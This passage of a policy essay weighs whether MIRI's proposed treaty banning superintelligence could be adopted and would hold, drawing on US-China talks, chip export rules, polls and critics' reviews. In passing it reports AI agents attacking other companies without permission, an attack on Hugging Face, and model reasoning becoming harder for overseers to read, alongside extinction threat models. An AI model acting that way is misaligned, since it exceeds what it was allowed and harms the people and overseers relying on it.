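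The American and Chinese militaries also want more automation. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

The understanding is weak evidence that either government would sign MIRI's agreement. A rule about who approves an attack limits how armed forces use AI, but not how capable companies can make it. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The promise and the warning channel resemble the first steps on MIRI's staged route to a ban, but MIRI's early stages also include tracking chips and telling the other side about large training runs. Officials have described neither as part of the dialogue.

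Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, MIRI's plan could stall early. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks, which MIRI's plan depends on.

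Meanwhile, the United States is trying to widen its lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under license because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, a treaty would become harder to verify, since the inspectors MIRI proposes would have more factories to watch, and a joint project would be less able to exclude outsiders.

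### What American voters want

Polls find that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI development, but support for a halt depends on the question. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* report polls about preventing superintelligence. The polls in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) concern AI development in general, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers whether to stop AI altogether.

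| Pollster and date | Sample | What the question was about | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% said it should | Vox |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
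| YouGov for CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow down, with "very few" wanting to stop completely | CBS News |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar plan to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

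Support for a pause was 20 points higher in the Data for Progress poll than in Politico's. Part of the gap comes from people who had no opinion. Among those who chose a side, 73% backed the Sanders–Casar plan (68 ÷ (68 + 25)) and 61% backed Politico's pause (48 ÷ (48 + 31)). Sampling error would not easily explain the remaining 12 points. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a proposal that included new safety rules, which may be easier to support than a pause whose only stated purpose was to reduce risk.

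The CBS result is consistent with the others, because a person can want to keep AI and still want a ban on superintelligence, as the signatories of the 2025 statement do. MIRI's agreement falls between banning all AI and banning only superintelligence, since people could keep today's AI but would have to give up more capable general models. None of these questions covered airstrikes, foreign inspectors or limits on research, and all the polls were American.

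Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They want the country to slow down and stay ahead, which it can do for long only if China slows down too. This is a good argument for negotiating with China, although probably few respondents have thought about what an agreement would involve.

They also support limits without sharing the book's near-certainty. In Politico's poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% a high risk of lost jobs. A government could respond to worries about hacking and jobs without restricting superintelligence.

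Public support was already at 63% in 2023, but the United States still had no law against superintelligence three years later, so a lack of support is probably not the main obstacle. Politicians may see little to gain from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Critics who doubt that states would agree

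Some reviewers of the book take the danger seriously but see no way to get a treaty. An academic with a background in national security wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* for LessWrong readers. The reviewer first thought extinction from AI was far-fetched and ended up unsure, but accepted at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than half of humanity or makes them suffer severely. The reviewer would immediately press a pause button if it had no side effects.

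The reviewer rejects the book's solution, writing that "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask", and compares asking for one to responding to a coming war between drug cartels with a stern resolution from the homeowners' association. The reviewer cites the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war a decade before the Second World War, and the Baruch Plan, which failed in what the reviewer considers much more favorable circumstances.

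The Baruch Plan is a better comparison than the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which had none of the inspections or penalties that make up most of MIRI's proposed agreement. The Baruch Plan provided for inspection, and the Soviet Union refused it anyway. But Soviet leaders could expect to survive building a bomb, and they might have answered differently if they had thought a single test would kill them.

That is essentially MIRI's reply. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to destroy themselves. The example only partly supports them. It shows that a reckless government will avoid an act it knows to be fatal, but also that it will build a forbidden weapon if it expects to survive. A government's behavior under a treaty would depend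 on whether it thought building superintelligence was more like using nuclear weapons or like acquiring them.

In the comments on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reader asked the reviewer for a better plan, and the reviewer had none. Only two ideas seemed large enough to the reviewer: a world government that bans AI, or forcing everyone who knows how to build it into a kind of monastery without technology. The reviewer doubted that either would work. Readers replied that an agreement among a few powers would take far less effort than a world government, and that signing one would make stronger measures easier to propose later. One of them still expected humanity to fail, because the Baruch Plan had failed, but thought a treaty was worth trying.

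The reviewer also suggested making AI development unprofitable, since someone will otherwise do it for the money. MIRI's agreement would partly do this if governments adopted it, because nobody could then legally sell a model trained above the agreement's limits without an exemption.

Scott Alexander takes the opposite view of treaties in his Astral Codex Ten *Book review*, saying he never doubted that the major countries could run a decent arms control system if they all agreed to. He says Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't explain how they would come to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares ask politicians to say openly that they would stop if other powers did, and everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote. Hassabis and Amodei have made offers like this for their companies, but Trump has made none for the United States.

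Alexander also suggests that people resist such warnings because they hear many predictions of disaster, such as falling sperm counts or the death of all insects, and cannot reorganize society for each one. They are usually right to wait. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led to the forced sterilization of millions of people, and the disaster never came. But waiting is sometimes a mistake, as when experts played down Covid while it was still confined to China. This resistance may explain why a 10% chance of extinction has not led governments to act, even though, as Scher and colleagues note, regulators act on far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. Nuclear regulators also know roughly how reactors fail, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligent machine.

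MIRI answers that political will can change quickly. Covid supports this, since governments closed schools and borders within weeks of dismissing the idea. But they acted after the virus had spread, and MIRI wants a ban that starts before the disaster. The attack on Hugging Face gave governments a chance to act on a smaller warning. In the following months, the American government got a voluntary accord and opened talks with China, but it did not restrict training. The reviewer on LessWrong thinks a more serious attack by an AI too weak to win could create the will to stop.

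### Critics who would take smaller steps

Alexander would not choose a ban now, even though he thinks one could be enforced. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and describes his approach as looking for the least bad incremental solutions. He would keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible ones such as Anthropic stay competitive, and study how AI systems form goals. He expects that when dangerous AI is closer, people will understand the threat better and public support will be easier to win. By his account, MIRI thinks this approach is far too weak for the threat.

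Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk goes after the reasoning behind the ban. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier says that she worries about superintelligence herself but rejects the book's account of how it would arrive. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The book says humanity gets only one try at aligning superintelligence.
2. This is true only if present models are so different from superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful.
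3. They would be that different if AI jumped suddenly from below human level to far above it. The book mentions such a jump in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it.
4. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, researchers can learn from each generation of models and correct their mistakes.

In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump, but Collier disagrees. Yudkowsky seems partly right, because even after gradual progress there would be a first system capable of killing everyone, and nobody could have tested a safety method on it beforehand. But Collier is right that gradual progress makes the earlier tests much more informative, which improves the odds of succeeding on the first try.

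Both can cite events from 2026. Agents misbehaved openly and their developers learned from it, as Collier would expect. But METR noticed Anthropic's acceleration late, so even continuous progress can be fast enough to surprise the people measuring it.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position. Its author expects the path to superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and thinks most of the effort should go into using them. The philosopher William MacAskill also wants society to have more options. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says the reply misunderstands his views and that the book comes closer to relying on a single solution. He says he was arguing against near-certain doom, and that he knows of nobody who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks only a global moratorium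 could reduce it.

Scher and colleagues come fairly close to that combination by arguing that even a 10% risk justifies the agreement they propose. A reader who accepts the 10% could still reject the agreement by showing that less drastic measures would reduce the risk nearly as much. For MacAskill and the others, the case against a ban depends on whether such measures exist.

MIRI replies to these critics that nobody can pick the last safe moment to stop, so measures that worked at every earlier step may still fail at the most important one. It can also point out that its own agreement includes steps. Better incident reports, records of where chips are and tests of inspection methods would be useful even to people who never want a ban. The two sides could work together on these for some time before they had to settle what comes next. But the draft treaty on the book's website comes with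 advice against starting small, so some of Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters are unwilling to wait.

### Critics who reject the danger

In 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published an article by Miotti calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence, and then a response from a veteran programmer who thinks the whole threat is a science-fiction trope. The programmer attacks three assumptions:

- *Intelligence is measurable.* He thinks it is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has more of it than a person.
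- *AI could improve itself without limit.* He points out that programs have long written or translated other programs, and that almost every real process eventually levels off.
- *AI could develop its own goals.* He considers it preposterous that a machine would decide to exterminate people as a nuisance.

The first objection would not affect MIRI's agreement much, because its limits depend on computing and its legal definition on the ability to destroy humanity, so inspectors would not have to measure intelligence. The second is true, but AI could still level off far above human ability. On the third, nobody has shown that AI would want to kill people, but OpenAI's agents did attack other companies without permission. The programmer is also reassured by being able to read a chatbot's reasoning, but OpenAI reported that this had become substantially harder with Astra.

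He argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to make vaccines or deflect asteroids. A ban might therefore lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. This is a fair objection, and MIRI's exemptions for safe uses such as medicine would only partly address it, since some discoveries might require a more capable general model.

He proposes government standards, independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, and a clear international statement against using AI to design deadly viruses. This is closer to Amodei's outline than to Trump's voluntary accord, so someone who laughs at the idea of extinction may still want companies to need approval for powerful systems.

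*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the book's "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer thinks a research ban backed by military force would keep the world on a permanent wartime footing. The reviewer also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability both to understand the world and to steer it, which makes any intelligent system dangerous by definition. This second objection is reasonable, since a system could in principle understand a great deal and do nothing. But companies are building agents that act, so the distinction between understanding and steering is less reassuring than it once was.

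MIRI argues that other powers could deter leaders who do not believe in the danger. This could work against a small country, but not against the United States or China, because MIRI's agreement starts with those two. For now, MIRI has to persuade a president who has called the warnings a hoax.

### Two meanings of "workable"

Some critics who call a ban unworkable mean that governments would never adopt it, while others mean that it would fail even if they did. A plan can have one problem without the other. Company promises were easy to adopt, but Anthropic weakened its own when rivals did not stop. A worldwide ban with inspectors would be much harder to adopt but, if it held, much more likely to prevent superintelligence.

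The critics use the word in both ways:

- Alexander doubts adoption. He thinks arms control would work once countries agreed to it.
- The reviewer on LessWrong doubts both. The comparison with a homeowners' resolution concerns whether a treaty would hold, and the Baruch Plan concerns whether states would sign.
- Collier reports that mainstream safety organizations think MIRI's policies cannot be implemented and would wreck the world economy if they were. The first complaint is about adoption. The second is about cost, which is a separate matter.
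- The programmer in Persuasion calls proposals like Miotti's "both unrealistic and ineffectual". Since he sees no danger of extinction, he cannot mean that a ban would fail to prevent it.
- Reason's reviewer fears what would happen if a ban succeeded.

Amodei likewise calls a full stop both infeasible and undesirable, and only the first word is about workability.

The choice between a ban and gradual measures depends heavily on whether the gradual measures would work. Suppose superintelligence would cause a disaster if nobody acted. Governments and companies are 90% likely to adopt gradual measures, which then prevent the disaster with probability *g*. Governments adopt a ban with probability *b*, and it then prevents the disaster 80% of the time. Both percentages are arbitrary. The gradual measures succeed with probability 0.9*g* and the ban with probability 0.8*b*, so the ban is more likely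 to succeed if *b* is above 1.125*g*.

| Chance that gradual measures work once adopted | The ban is the better bet if its chance of adoption is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 90% | No chance is high enough |

Someone who thinks gradual measures are nearly useless should campaign for a ban even if it has only a 2% chance of adoption, while someone who gives those measures a 50% chance of preventing disaster should support a ban only if it is more likely than not to pass. These two people could agree completely about Trump, Xi and the polls and still choose different plans. A critic who says governments will not agree to a ban therefore also has to show that the measures they would agree to have a reasonable chance of preventing disaster.

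The example leaves out the benefits people would lose under a ban if superintelligence turned out to be safe, which Alexander thinks is more likely than not. It also assumes that people must choose one plan. Gradual steps might make a ban more likely by giving governments practice with inspections, or less likely by convincing them that the problem is under control. Compulsory incident reports, which Triolo thinks the warning channel would need, fit either strategy. Alexander wants more transparency from AI companies for its own sake, and MIRI would need governments to learn of accidents in order to be alarmed by them.
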